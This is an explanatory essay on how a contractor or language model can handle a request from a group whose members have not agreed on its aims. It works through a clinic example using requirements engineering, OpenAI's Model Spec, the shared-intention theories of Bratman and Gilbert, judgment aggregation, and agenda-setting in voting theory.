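# Requests from groups whose members have not agreed what they want

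## What it means for a group to ask without having agreed

Teams, organizations and households often ask for work before their members have agreed what it should achieve. One person writes the request, and whoever does the work, whether a contractor, a colleague or a language model, must rely mostly on that person's words. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do before anyone builds it, have written about this problem for decades. Philosophers and economists have studied parts of it under other names, and researchers who test language models have recently encountered it too.

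Suppose a small clinic has a manager, a receptionist and a doctor. The manager asks a developer for "a booking page that fills our empty slots". The receptionist wants to approve each booking before it enters the calendar, and the doctor wants blocks of time that no patient can book. The three have never discussed it. A developer who takes the manager's request literally will build a page that offers patients every gap in the calendar and confirms each booking at once, since that is the most direct way to fill slots. A week later the receptionist finds bookings that nobody checked, and the doctor finds a patient booked into the hour set aside for reading test results. The developer followed the request, but the manager had worded it on behalf of all three, as "our empty slots", without consulting the other two.

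### Who is who

The manager is the *requester*, the member who puts the request into words. The manager, receptionist and doctor together form the *commissioning group*, the people on whose behalf someone requests the task and who will live with the result. Such a group has a *settled collective intent* when its members have agreed on an aim specific enough to guide the work, or have authorized someone to fix one. For example, if the receptionist and the doctor accept that the manager decides how booking works, the manager's request expresses what the clinic wants, even if both of them dislike it. A job title seldom settles how far such authority extends. A manager who can choose software without asking anyone may have no say over which hours a doctor keeps free.

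*Stakeholder* is a wider term. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025), the standard vocabulary for an international certificate in the field, applies it to any person or organization that influences a system's requirements or is affected by the system. *Stakeholder (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work on systems engineering, collects definitions from international standards. These refer to a "right, share, claim, or interest" in the system, and one lists maintainers and regulatory bodies alongside users. The clinic's patients are stakeholders under any of these definitions, although they asked for nothing. A developer could hardly consult every stakeholder of a booking page, but could consult the whole commissioning group in two more conversations.

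Glinz also distinguishes the client, who orders a system, from the customer, who receives it. Either may be an organization, so an invoice can name a clinic as the client when only one person at the clinic has spoken.

The same glossary defines a *requirement* as a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that the system shall have, or a written record of either. At the clinic, the doctor perceives a need for protected time, which so far is a requirement only in the first sense. Nobody has written it down, and the clinic has not yet decided whether the page shall provide it.

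A *principal* is a person on whose behalf an agent, human or artificial, acts. When a freelancer works for a single customer, the principal and the requester are the same person, so the distinction doesn't matter. At the clinic, it is unclear whether the developer works for the manager alone or also for the receptionist and the doctor. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats the several users of one AI agent as several principals, each with their own aims and private information. It argues that the agent needs an explicit rule for arbitrating between them, which training on single users does not supply. Those principals all talk to the agent, whereas the receptionist and the doctor have sent no message to anyone.

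### Agreement left unsaid, conflict, and no view yet

"They have not agreed" can describe three states of affairs, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

The members may agree but not have said so. Suppose all three take it for granted that a new patient's first visit needs a double slot, and the manager leaves this out because nobody at the clinic would think to mention it. Here it is enough to ask, and almost any member could answer. Glinz, van Loenhoud and colleagues (2022), in *Foundation Level Handbook*, the textbook for the certificate, call this implicit shared understanding and accept that teams which do not write everything down must rely on it. They also warn that it may be false, because people can believe they understand something the same way when they don't. In their example, a couple agree that they want a garden swing for their children, but each can have a different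 swing in mind. One member's assurance that "we all want this" is therefore fairly weak evidence that they do. The handbook suggests more concrete checks, such as showing people a prototype or an example of the expected outcome. A mock-up of next Tuesday's calendar, with the doctor's quiet hour on offer to patients, would probably reveal more than a meeting about principles.

The members may instead hold conflicting views. The manager wants instant confirmation so that patients do not go to another clinic, while the receptionist wants to approve each booking. Further questions would only make the conflict clearer. The clinic needs negotiation, which Glinz describes as a process in which stakeholders work toward an agreement that resolves the conflict. He gives "requirements conflict" two senses, and the clinic has examples of both. In the first, the requirements are incompatible, as the same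 page cannot both confirm every booking instantly and hold every booking for approval. In the second, the stakeholders disagree about a requirement. Protected blocks are technically easy and compatible with an approval step, but the manager may still object to them because each block leaves fewer slots to fill. A better design would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about whether the clinic should want the blocks at all.

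Glinz and colleagues list the usual ways to resolve such a conflict. The parties can talk until they all prefer one option, settle for a compromise, vote, let someone with more authority overrule them, or pay for a system with variants. A compromise may contain something that nobody initially proposed, such as instant confirmation for returning patients and approval for new ones. Whatever the method, the handbook advises getting the parties to accept it before anyone applies it, on the ground that people who rejected the method will not accept its outcome. A developer who privately picks a middle course, however fair, has skipped that step.

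Conflicts of this kind are also easy to miss. According to the handbook, most tend to stay hidden because people avoid or deny them, and they show indirectly, through indifference, pedantry, endless requests for detail, and documents that contradict each other. It advises engineers who find no conflict to worry that they have overlooked some. A receptionist who says "whatever you think" about the new page may agree with the manager, may have lost this argument a year ago, or may not have thought about the page at all.

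That last possibility, that some members have formed no view yet, is a separate condition. Perhaps nobody at the clinic has considered whether a patient may cancel online an hour before the appointment. If the developer asks, the doctor may say "I don't know" or make up an answer on the spot. The second is riskier, because the answer sounds like a preference but might change after a week of real cancellations. Members without a view have nothing to report when asked and no position to negotiate from. They have to deliberate, which means learning the options, thinking through how each would affect their day, and forming a view, preferably together.

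The vocabulary of requirements engineering fits this case least well. Glinz measures the adequacy of a requirement against the desires that stakeholders "had actually in mind" when they stated it, which presupposes that they had something in mind. His definition of elicitation fits better because it covers seeking, capturing and consolidating requirements, and potentially their "creation" too. The handbook recommends scenarios, which are short accounts of how people would use the system, as a way to explore alternatives early. These techniques can also shape what a group's members come to want. If the developer's mock-up is the first thing the doctor sees about cancellations, it may strongly influence the doctor's eventual view.

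A single request can involve unspoken agreement, conflict and missing views at once. People at the clinic may silently agree about double slots, clash over approval and have no view on cancellations. These cases look alike to the developer, because in each one only the manager has spoken. A developer who mistakes a conflict for unspoken agreement will ask one person and build the page that one side wants. If the developer mistakes a missing view for a conflict, they may call a vote on options that nobody has examined.

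### Why a clarifying question may not help

Ambiguity is a property of wording. Glinz defines unambiguity as the degree to which a requirement cannot be understood differently by different people. The manager's request is ambiguous because "empty" could mean any time without a patient in it, or any time the doctor is willing to give to a patient. If a careful developer asks which, and the manager chooses the first, the request is no longer ambiguous, but the doctor's protected hours are now open for booking because they have no patients in them.

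The manager's honest answer settles what the manager means by the request, but the group may have another reading of it, or none. The exchange has also made things worse in one respect, because the vague sentence might have made the developer hesitate, while the precise one looks like the clinic's decision.

A request can be clear even if the group has not agreed on it. Two of the three people at the clinic would object to "Patients may book any unfilled quarter-hour without approval", though all of them would understand it. A united group can also make a vague request, which any member can then clarify. A rough test for agreement is to ask each member what they want. If the wording is the only problem, all three will give the same answer. Different answers suggest a conflict, and no answer suggests that a member has not yet formed a view. The test can miss a disagreement, since the couple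 with the swing would both have answered "a swing". It also requires access to more than one member, which the person doing the work often lacks.

The developer can ask the manager who else uses the calendar and whether they have seen the request. That is a better question than the one about "empty", but the manager would partly be guessing, since the three have never talked about booking. In requirements engineering, as Glinz uses the terms, verification confirms that a system fulfils its specification, and validation confirms that it matches its stakeholders' needs. The finished booking page would pass verification against the clarified request but fail validation because it would not meet the doctor's needs.

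### How a language model receives the request

A developer who visits the clinic might overhear the receptionist or notice the doctor's handwritten "keep free" on the wall calendar, but a language model gets only what someone puts into its input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes this input as a conversation, which is a list of messages. Each message has content and a role that marks its source: "system" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for instructions from whoever built the application, "user" for what the end user types, and two further roles for the model's own replies and the output of programs. When instructions clash, the role determines which prevails, with system messages ranking above developer messages and developer messages above user messages.

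If the manager types the request into ChatGPT, the model receives the manager's sentence as a user message, possibly after a system message that the manager never sees. The format's other fields specify where a message should go, settings such as maximum length, and whether the model has finished its turn. No field records whom the user speaks for or who else the result will affect, so the model has information about the receptionist and the doctor only if some text mentions them.

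Even then their standing is odd. If the manager pastes in an email from the doctor, the model can read it, but quoted text has no authority by default under OpenAI's rules. A plea in the email to keep Thursdays free therefore counts as information about the doctor, not as an instruction. If all three share one login and type in turn, their messages all arrive with the role "user", and when two messages at the same level contradict each other, the later one supersedes the earlier. That rule is sensible for one person who changes their mind, but applied literally to three people who disagree, it gives the decision to whoever types last. When another company's software passes the request on through OpenAI's API, the model may not even be able to tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

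OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that its foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, which means models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, beyond the literal instruction. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer the work within both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally the same, with later commands still overriding earlier ones at the same level. Under the new text, the model should also seek clarification as needed.

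All of this should help a model work out what the manager means, but it does less for the manager's colleagues. In one of the document's examples, as Infobae reports it, a person is comparing job offers, and the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. At the clinic, only the manager would see and correct the assumptions, unless the manager showed them to the other two. The format limits only what a model receives, though, so a model can still ask who else uses the calendar, just as a developer can.

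### What kinds of evidence exist

No single field covers all of the clinic's situation. Philosophers ask what would have to be true for the clinic itself, and not just three people who work there, to intend something. Voting theorists take the members' preferences as given and work out how much the person who frames the choice can influence the result. Neither the philosophers nor the voting theorists can tell us what real groups do.

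Field studies and interviews in organizations show how conflicting requirements come up and how people handle them. They provide weak evidence about whether another approach would have worked better, which trials comparing methods for settling requirements can test more directly. Researchers have also used household spending data and studies inside homes to examine a related question about families, whether a couple behaves like one client or two.

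Controlled experiments can show how language models handle requests. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), for instance, gives models pairs of conflicting instructions with no rule about which takes priority. Other experiments test whether a model favours the person who is typing. Experiments in which an AI system facilitates a group are relevant to whether the manager, the receptionist and the doctor would reach an agreement more easily with an AI's help once they sat down together.

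## Philosophical accounts of when a group has an intention

Suppose the clinic's three members eventually talk and agree that they should have "a booking page", but don't mention approval, protected hours or cancellations. It isn't obvious whether the clinic now intends anything, or how much. Some philosophers locate a group's intention in the members' own intentions, provided these fit together. Others locate it in a commitment that the members make jointly, or in the procedures by which a group turns its members' views into a single view.

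### Intentions that interlock

An individual's plans usually leave details open. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan gives him reason to buy an airline ticket and rules out flying to Paris instead, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Someone with a partial plan is under rational pressure to fill it in on time, to keep it consistent with their other plans, and not to reconsider it without new information. Bratman proposes that a shared intention can arise from ordinary plans like these if several people's plans connect in the right way.

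Take two people who intend to travel to Boston together. They share that intention, on this account, if five conditions hold:

- Each intends that the two of them travel together.
- Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention, which excludes getting the other person there in the trunk of a car.
- Each intends that they do so by way of sub-plans that mesh, and by responding to one another along the way.
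- Each person's intention persists, other things equal, if but only if the other's does.
- All of this is largely out in the open, so that each has access to evidence of it.

*Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) restates Bratman's 1993 version as requiring common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. The members can have different reasons. For example, the manager may want a booking page for the income, and the receptionist may want it to reduce phone calls.

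Hardly any of this was in place when the manager first wrote to the developer. The manager intended that "we" get a booking page, but the other two had expressed no such intention. Bratman argues that a person who doesn't control what others do can still intend a joint action if they can be confident that the others will intend it too, partly because of that person's own intention. The manager had asked nobody, and so had little basis for that confidence.

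After the short conversation, all three can intend that the clinic get a booking page, count on one another's intentions, and know that they do, though their plans for the page may still clash. Bratman requires the members to intend that their sub-plans mesh, but a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he does not explicitly require the sub-plans to mesh in fact. Two people can intend to paint a house together while one has blue in mind and the other red, as long as both intend to agree on a colour scheme they can carry out together. Likewise, the manager can share an intention with the receptionist even if the manager hopes for instant confirmation and the receptionist hopes for approval. But a manager who plans to brief the developer before the receptionist hears about it leaves no room for the receptionist's plan.

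So the clinic intends to have a booking page, and that intention gives the three of them a framework for bargaining over what kind, but it includes no instruction about confirmation. However, Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. A missing condition is therefore a reason to doubt that a group shares an intention, but it doesn't prove that the group lacks one.

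### A commitment that no member can cancel alone

Gilbert doubts that any structure of personal intentions could be enough for a shared intention, because people can drop their personal intentions at will. In one of her examples, Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to go shopping when Queenie announces, halfway there, that she is going no further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, and "We're on our way to the shops!" seems to explain fully why not. Gilbert concludes that people need each other's concurrence to change or cancel a shared intention, unless they have some special understanding. They also owe it to each other to act in keeping with the intention, so Rom has the standing to rebuke Queenie for stopping.

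On Margaret Gilbert's account, people share an intention to do something if and only if they are jointly committed to intend, as a body, to do it. They create this commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know that this has happened. Intending "as a body" means acting, as far as possible, as a single agent with that intention would.

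If each of the three said something like "yes, let's", their conversation between patients probably created such a commitment. The manager can no longer drop the booking page without the other two's agreement, and has grounds for complaint if the receptionist refuses to discuss it. Gilbert also thinks that people who share an intention are committed not to capriciously reject a reasonable proposal for carrying it out. The receptionist should therefore take the proposal for instant confirmation seriously, but nobody has committed to it yet, so the receptionist can turn it down for a good reason, such as a history of patients booking the wrong kind of appointment.

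A group can also commit itself through one person. According to *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022), members can openly express their readiness to be jointly committed, "within certain limits", by one member's decisions. If the clinic's members have given their manager this role, the manager's decisions determine what the clinic intends, but only within those limits.

Bratman agrees that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but denies that these are part of what a shared intention is. He argues that members of a string quartet can play beautifully together even if they all insist that nobody owes anybody anything. Gilbert had already discussed a similar case of Bratman's, in which two duet-singers each reserve the right to change their mind. She reads it as a side-agreement that each may proceed as if there were no obligations, so she does not treat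 it as a counterexample to her view. At the clinic, if the manager cancels the page, on Gilbert's view the receptionist can object that the manager had no right to do that alone. On Bratman's view, the manager may only have been inconsistent, unless a promise or some other moral obligation was involved.

Bratman and Gilbert also disagree about parsimony. Bratman explains shared intention without adding any fundamentally new element to those that explain individual planning, while Gilbert needs only one clause but introduces a new concept. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, stresses how similar the theories are and questions whether Bratman's is more parsimonious.

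### Consistent judgments from members who disagree

Neither theory explains how a group could have a view on a question that divides its members. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, study groups that have to answer several connected questions. They argue that groups can be "rationally devoted to a range of different purposes" only if they can form and uphold collective judgments that are consistent and include whatever follows from them. This suggests testing whether a group is an agent in its own right by checking whether its procedures give it consistent attitudes that it can act on. The judgments they study are yes-or-no answers. When members rank options instead, a group can run into majority cycles, which voting theory covers.

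Suppose the clinic must decide whether the new page should offer evening slots. All three members accept the rule that the clinic should offer them if and only if demand is high and staff can cover them.

| | Demand is high | Staff can cover | So open evening slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor | yes | no | no |
| Receptionist | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | no (1 to 2) |

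Each person's answers are consistent, but the group's majority answers are not, because a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts, where three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

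The clinic has two obvious ways to reach a decision. With a conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on evening slots, and the proposal fails by two votes to one. The clinic then has no collective reasons for its decision, and to supply them it must reject a premise that most of its members accept. With a premise-based procedure, the members vote on demand and on staffing, and the results determine whether the clinic opens evening slots. It then opens them although two of its three members are opposed. A developer who surveys the members about demand and staffing will therefore get the opposite answer from one who asks directly about evening slots, even though both report the members' views accurately.

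All this depends on everyone accepting the rule. If the doctor wants free evenings regardless of demand, the clinic has an ordinary conflict, and combining votes more carefully will not resolve it.

#### The impossibility result

Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit consider any group of two or more people who judge at least two logically independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. They set three conditions on a procedure for turning the members' judgments into the group's:

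- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if, for each claim on the list, the group accepts the claim or its negation. They are consistent if the group never accepts both, and deductively closed if it accepts every claim on the list that follows from others it has accepted.

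The clinic's votes show why. Two members accept the premise that demand is high, two accept the premise that staff can cover, and two, the doctor and the receptionist, deny that both premises are true. Anonymity and systematicity together require equal treatment for claims with equal numbers of supporters, so the clinic must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept that both premises are true, which contradicts the denial. If it accepts none, it has not accepted the denial, so completeness requires it to accept that both premises are true. It must then accept that demand is high, which contradicts its having accepted none of the three.

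The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Their votes cancel out, so the majorities stay the same. In groups with an even number of members, a similar set of votes produces a tie between "both are true" and its denial.

#### Which condition to give up

A group that wants coherent judgments therefore has to relax at least one condition. The premise-based procedure violates systematicity, because it decides some claims by vote and others by inference. It works well if the members agree on which claims are the premises, but List and Pettit see no independent way to identify them. For example, the doctor might start from the view that the clinic should not open in the evening and conclude that staff cannot cover it.

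The clinic could instead give up anonymity and let the manager decide, and it would then open evening slots. List and Pettit also describe a milder arrangement, in which one person decides only when the votes produce a paradox, and the other members can appeal the decision.

Universal domain is unnecessary if the members' views are similar enough. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that the paradox disappears if the members are "unidimensionally aligned", meaning they can stand in a line so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of people, majority voting then reproduces the judgments of the person in the middle. The clinic's members cannot form such a line. Each of them is alone on one question (the receptionist on demand, the doctor on staffing, the manager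 on evening slots), so each would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. If discussion convinced the doctor that demand was low, they could line up as manager, receptionist, doctor. The clinic would then hold the receptionist's judgments and stay closed in the evenings.

The clinic could also give up completeness and adopt only claims supported by a supermajority. List and Pettit report that, with *k* claims, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees consistency. Here *k* is three, counting each claim and its negation as one, so a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes. In a group of three that means unanimity, so the clinic would have no view about demand, staffing or evening slots. The last two options are to tolerate contradictions, or to accept claims without accepting what follows from them. List and Pettit find both unattractive because such irrational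 judgments could hardly guide action.

All three members accept "a booking page," so it passes any of the sensible procedures. But the clinic has no agreed way of answering the connected questions that come next, so it can't turn that one clear judgment into a brief for the developer.

### Whether agreement on a label is enough

One may object that people can agree on a phrase without intending the same thing, as the couple did with their garden swing. If the manager pictures a page where patients can take any open appointment, and the doctor pictures one where they send in requests, perhaps there is no single thing they both intend.

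The natural reply, on Bratman's view, is that plans are always partial. A person can intend to go to Boston without having decided how to leave the airport. This is convincing when the members know that they have left something open and expect to settle it together. It is less convincing if each has privately filled in the details and assumes that the others have done the same, because then only the label is common knowledge. The best evidence is probably what the members do when they discover the difference. If they start adjusting their plans, they shared an intention that had yet to be filled in. They agreed on less than they thought if the doctor would rather have no page than one that exposes the protected hours.

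A shared intention can be too general to guide the developer. The three members can share an intention to have a booking page but have no settled collective intention about how it should confirm a booking.

### Commitments that nobody put into words

Gilbert thinks a joint commitment can form without an explicit agreement. In her example, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and the two exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. They now intend to go, although neither proposed it to the other. A commitment can also form gradually, over a much longer time than a conversation takes.

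This raises the worry that silence could also commit people. Suppose the receptionist has followed the manager's booking routine for months without complaint. The manager might say that the clinic committed itself to that routine long ago. Gilbert's conditions partly answer this worry. They require each person to be ready to commit and to express that readiness openly, in a way that all the others know about. Putting up with a routine expresses much less than that. But a nod in the corridor may express readiness to have a booking page or just a wish to get back to work, and a developer who was not there has little chance of telling which.

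Gilbert accepts that a person can enter a joint commitment under coercion. If someone threatens to blow up your house unless you play tennis tomorrow, and you sincerely reply "Okay, let's do it!", the two of you intend to play. You owe it to the other player to turn up, even if, all things considered, it is permissible to stay at home. By the same reasoning, a receptionist who agrees to instant confirmation for fear of losing the job may have joined a real commitment. A group's commitment is therefore rather poor evidence that its members want the result.

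### Attitudes that no member holds

The accounts disagree most about whether a group can intend something that none of its members intends. Gilbert gives the example of Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each decides to go only halfway but doesn't tell the other. When a friend then asks how far they intend to go, Olive says that their intention is to reach the top, and Gilbert thinks she is right. Bratman, by contrast, holds that the core of a shared intention is that each person intends the joint activity.

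Bratman and Gilbert disagree about whether an agreement is enough to create a shared intention. Bratman had objected that people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it. Gilbert accepts this, but she finds it intuitive that an agreement is enough, so she concludes against Bratman that people can share an intention without any matching personal intentions. Those who don't share her intuition can resist the argument. Bratman's theory seems to me more useful for predicting how far Ned and Olive will walk, and Gilbert's for saying what each may hold the other to.

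List and Pettit describe an equally strange possibility, in which voting commits a group to an action that all its members oppose. The three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three vote against the sacrifice. Under a premise-based procedure, which follows the votes on the premises, the company gives up the pay rise.

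Many people would refuse to call that the company's own decision. The argument for doing so is that groups often have to justify what they do by reasons they have already endorsed. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then must decide in September whether to cut other spending. It can't ignore its earlier promises. This argument is fairly strong for a group that has adopted such a procedure, or at least has a public record to answer for. It doesn't support a developer who infers from a staff survey that the clinic "wants" evening slots, because nobody at the clinic agreed to have their answers used that way.

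### Signs that a group has no settled intent

On all of these accounts, a group can have a settled intent even if its members have different reasons for it. The group's plan can guide a developer without fixing every detail. A member's reluctance is not decisive evidence against a settled intent if that member has accepted someone else's authority to choose.

The members' dealings with one another provide stronger evidence. If they have never made their views on a question known to one another, they have expressed no readiness to commit and have little evidence of each other's intentions. A settled intent is also less likely if two members have incompatible plans and neither means to adjust, or if the answer depends on how the question is worded and the members have accepted no method for choosing. These facts matter most when nobody has authorized the requester to decide, or when the question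 is outside the requester's authority. The clinic's disagreement about confirmation is an example, because the manager and the receptionist want incompatible things, they have not discussed them, and neither has agreed to let the other choose.

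## Voting theory: how the person who puts the question can decide the answer

If the clinic's members agree to settle their differences by majority vote, someone still has to decide which options they will consider and in what order. Voting theorists call this person the *agenda setter*. At the clinic, it will probably be the manager, who already writes to the developer.

### A majority against every option

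The developer has time to build one of three versions this year. With A, open booking, patients take any free slot and the page confirms it at once. With B, the receptionist approves each booking. With C, the page confirms at once but hides the doctor's protected blocks.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A | B | C |
| Receptionist | B | C | A |
| Doctor | C | A | B |

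The manager thinks blocks would lose the clinic more bookings than approval would. Hiding the blocks would at least spare the receptionist the worst mistakes. The doctor ranks approval last because the receptionist would keep knocking to ask about doubtful cases.

If they vote on two versions at a time, the manager and the doctor choose A over B, the manager and the receptionist choose B over C, and the receptionist and the doctor choose C over A. Whichever version the clinic builds, two of the three members would have preferred the same other version. This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. As in the discursive dilemma, the majority's views are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent.

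The manager can get open booking by proposing to "sort out the details first". The first vote is then B against C, which B wins before losing to A. If the clinic starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. In each case, the version that enters last wins. The developer would hear that the clinic voted twice and chose A by two votes to one. That is true, but the clinic never voted on A against C, the only version that could have beaten A.

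All this assumes that people vote for the version they like better in each round. A receptionist who thinks ahead would see that B, after beating C, will lose to A. By voting for C in the first round, the receptionist can get C, their second choice, instead of A, their third. A manager who wants A and expects this can get it by starting with A against C and keeping B for last. The doctor, knowing that C would lose to B, then votes for A over C, and A goes on to beat B. The order still decides the result when voters think ahead, but the manager needs a different order.

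If each member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would occur one time in eighteen (12 of the 216 combinations). Real preferences are not random, though, and cycles do not occur if the options lie on a single scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, reports Farber and Frickey's argument that American legislators' votes fit a scale from conservative to liberal well enough to prevent cycles, in which case the legislator in the middle gets their way. The clinic's three versions fit no such scale, because each is somebody's last choice, and the middle option on a scale could not be anyone's last choice.

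### Steering a group by a series of votes

With three fixed versions, the manager can get only one of the three. A setter who can keep inventing new proposals is far more powerful, as McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. Lupia and McCubbins describe his model in *Lost in Translation* as a plane on which every point is a possible policy. Each member has an ideal point and votes for whichever of two policies is closer to it. The setter puts a proposal against the current policy, the winner becomes the current policy, and the setter proposes again. After enough rounds of voting, the setter can lead the group to any point on the plane.

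The theorem doesn't apply if there is a policy that no other policy can defeat in a vote. When three members choose among policies represented as points on a plane, such a policy exists only if the members' ideal points lie on a straight line.

Suppose the clinic has to choose how many days ahead patients may book and how many hours' notice they must give to cancel. The manager wants 40 days and 20 hours, the receptionist 20 days and 20 hours, and the doctor 30 days and 40 hours. Each of them minds being a day away from their ideal as much as being an hour away. The current policy is 30 days and 25 hours. If the manager proposed 40 days and 20 hours straight away, both of the others would vote against it, but the manager can get that policy adopted in three votes. The table shows how far each policy is from each member's ideal.

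| Policy | Manager | Receptionist | Doctor | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, 25 hours (now) | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.0 | |
| 40 days, 30 hours | 10.0 | 22.4 | 14.1 | manager, doctor |
| 16 days, 40 hours | 31.2 | 20.4 | 14.0 | receptionist, doctor |
| 40 days, 20 hours | 0.0 | 20.0 | 22.4 | manager, receptionist |

Nobody has changed their mind, and every step had a majority. The manager could even have used the third vote to pass 18 days and no notice, which all three like less than what they had at the start. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result beyond distances on a map. The only conditions are that members' preferences change without sudden jumps and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey concluded that a setter can then generally reach almost any policy, including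 one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

To control the outcome in this example, the manager has to know the others' wishes almost exactly, because the second vote depends on the doctor preferring a policy 14.0 away to one 14.1 away. The manager must also risk getting stuck with 16 days and 40 hours, and must end the voting at the right moment, since the original policy would beat the final one by two votes to one. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, find that it is much easier to move a group toward the middle of its members' positions than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end somewhere near the centre.

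Lupia and McCubbins object to McKelvey's assumptions that another vote takes no time or effort and that everyone knows what each policy would bring. People with limited time and imperfect knowledge will often leave a decision alone, even if a majority could overturn it. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast had earlier attributed the stability of legislatures to rules that limit what members can propose. William Riker replied that groups choose their rules too, so the losers will try to change them. A three-person clinic has few rules to fight over, but its members are busy, so I expect most chains of votes to stop after the first or second.

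Some evidence comes from an actual committee. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew partly out of a decision its researchers were involved in. It reports that a person who controls only the agenda appears able to control a group's decision, within a range of circumstances whose limits were not yet known.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

A setter can do well even if the group votes only once, provided the others can only accept or refuse the proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled officials such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents then approve or reject. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a fallback that the law usually specifies and the setter can't change. In the basic model, the setter knows how everyone will vote and wants the largest budget that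 will pass. Voters approve any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback, and the setter needs half of the votes.

Suppose the clinic's doctor has 20 appointment slots a day, and the question is how many to release online. The manager would like to release 20, the doctor 12 and the receptionist 6. Each person prefers whichever number is closer to their ideal, whether it is above or below. This is the variant in which the setter, here the manager, has the highest ideal and doesn't want to go beyond it.

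If the clinic releases no slots now, rejecting a proposal leaves it with none. The doctor's ideal is 12 slots, which is closer to 20 than to none. The manager can therefore propose 20 and win with the doctor's vote, although the receptionist objects and the doctor would much prefer 12.

If the clinic already releases 10 slots, refusing leaves the doctor only 2 short of the preferred 12, so the doctor will accept anything from 10 to 14. The receptionist will accept no increase. The manager can get 14 if the doctor votes yes when indifferent, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, and 13 otherwise. In general, when the fallback is below 12, the highest number the doctor will accept is 24 minus the fallback.

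| Slots released if they refuse | Most the manager can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 |

A more generous fallback can therefore leave the manager with less. The doctor compares the offer with what happens after a refusal, and never gets to compare it with 12 slots. When the fallback is worse, the doctor has more to lose by refusing. In the last row, the doctor and the receptionist would both prefer 12 slots to 16, but only the manager can propose a change, and the manager has no reason to propose that one.

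If anyone could make a proposal, 12 would beat every other number, because the doctor would always have one colleague on their side. Romer and Rosenthal treat this middle position as the usual prediction for open competition, and their model shows how far from it a group can end up when only one person can make proposals.

In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them would like to reduce. They also proposed a test in Oregon, where school boards could levy an amount without a vote that depended on the district's finances in 1916. Districts where this amount was low should end up with larger budgets, other things equal, because rejecting the board's proposal there could leave the schools with little or nothing. If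 budgets simply matched what the median voter wanted, the amount should make no difference.

Romer and Rosenthal do not think that controlled agendas are always worse. With an agenda setter, a group always reaches a decision and does so with less effort, while open majority voting may produce a cycle. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), they went on to consider uncertain turnout and setters who can exploit a series of votes.

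### Whether the vote reveals an intention

A developer who receives the winning version may have to work out what the clinic meant by it. Courts face the same problem with vague statutes. Shepsle argued in a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", that judges have no single intent to look for. He called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression." Majority rule cannot guarantee coherent choices, so the order of the votes may determine a law's content. According to Tan, Shepsle and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also objected that legislators vote yes for too many reasons, such as personal taste, considered judgment, or a guess about what constituents want.

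The clinic's first agenda fits this argument. A won with the votes of the manager, who wanted it, and the doctor, who was voting against approval. If the developer later has to decide whether open booking should include the hour before lunch, they can't do so by asking what the majority intended.

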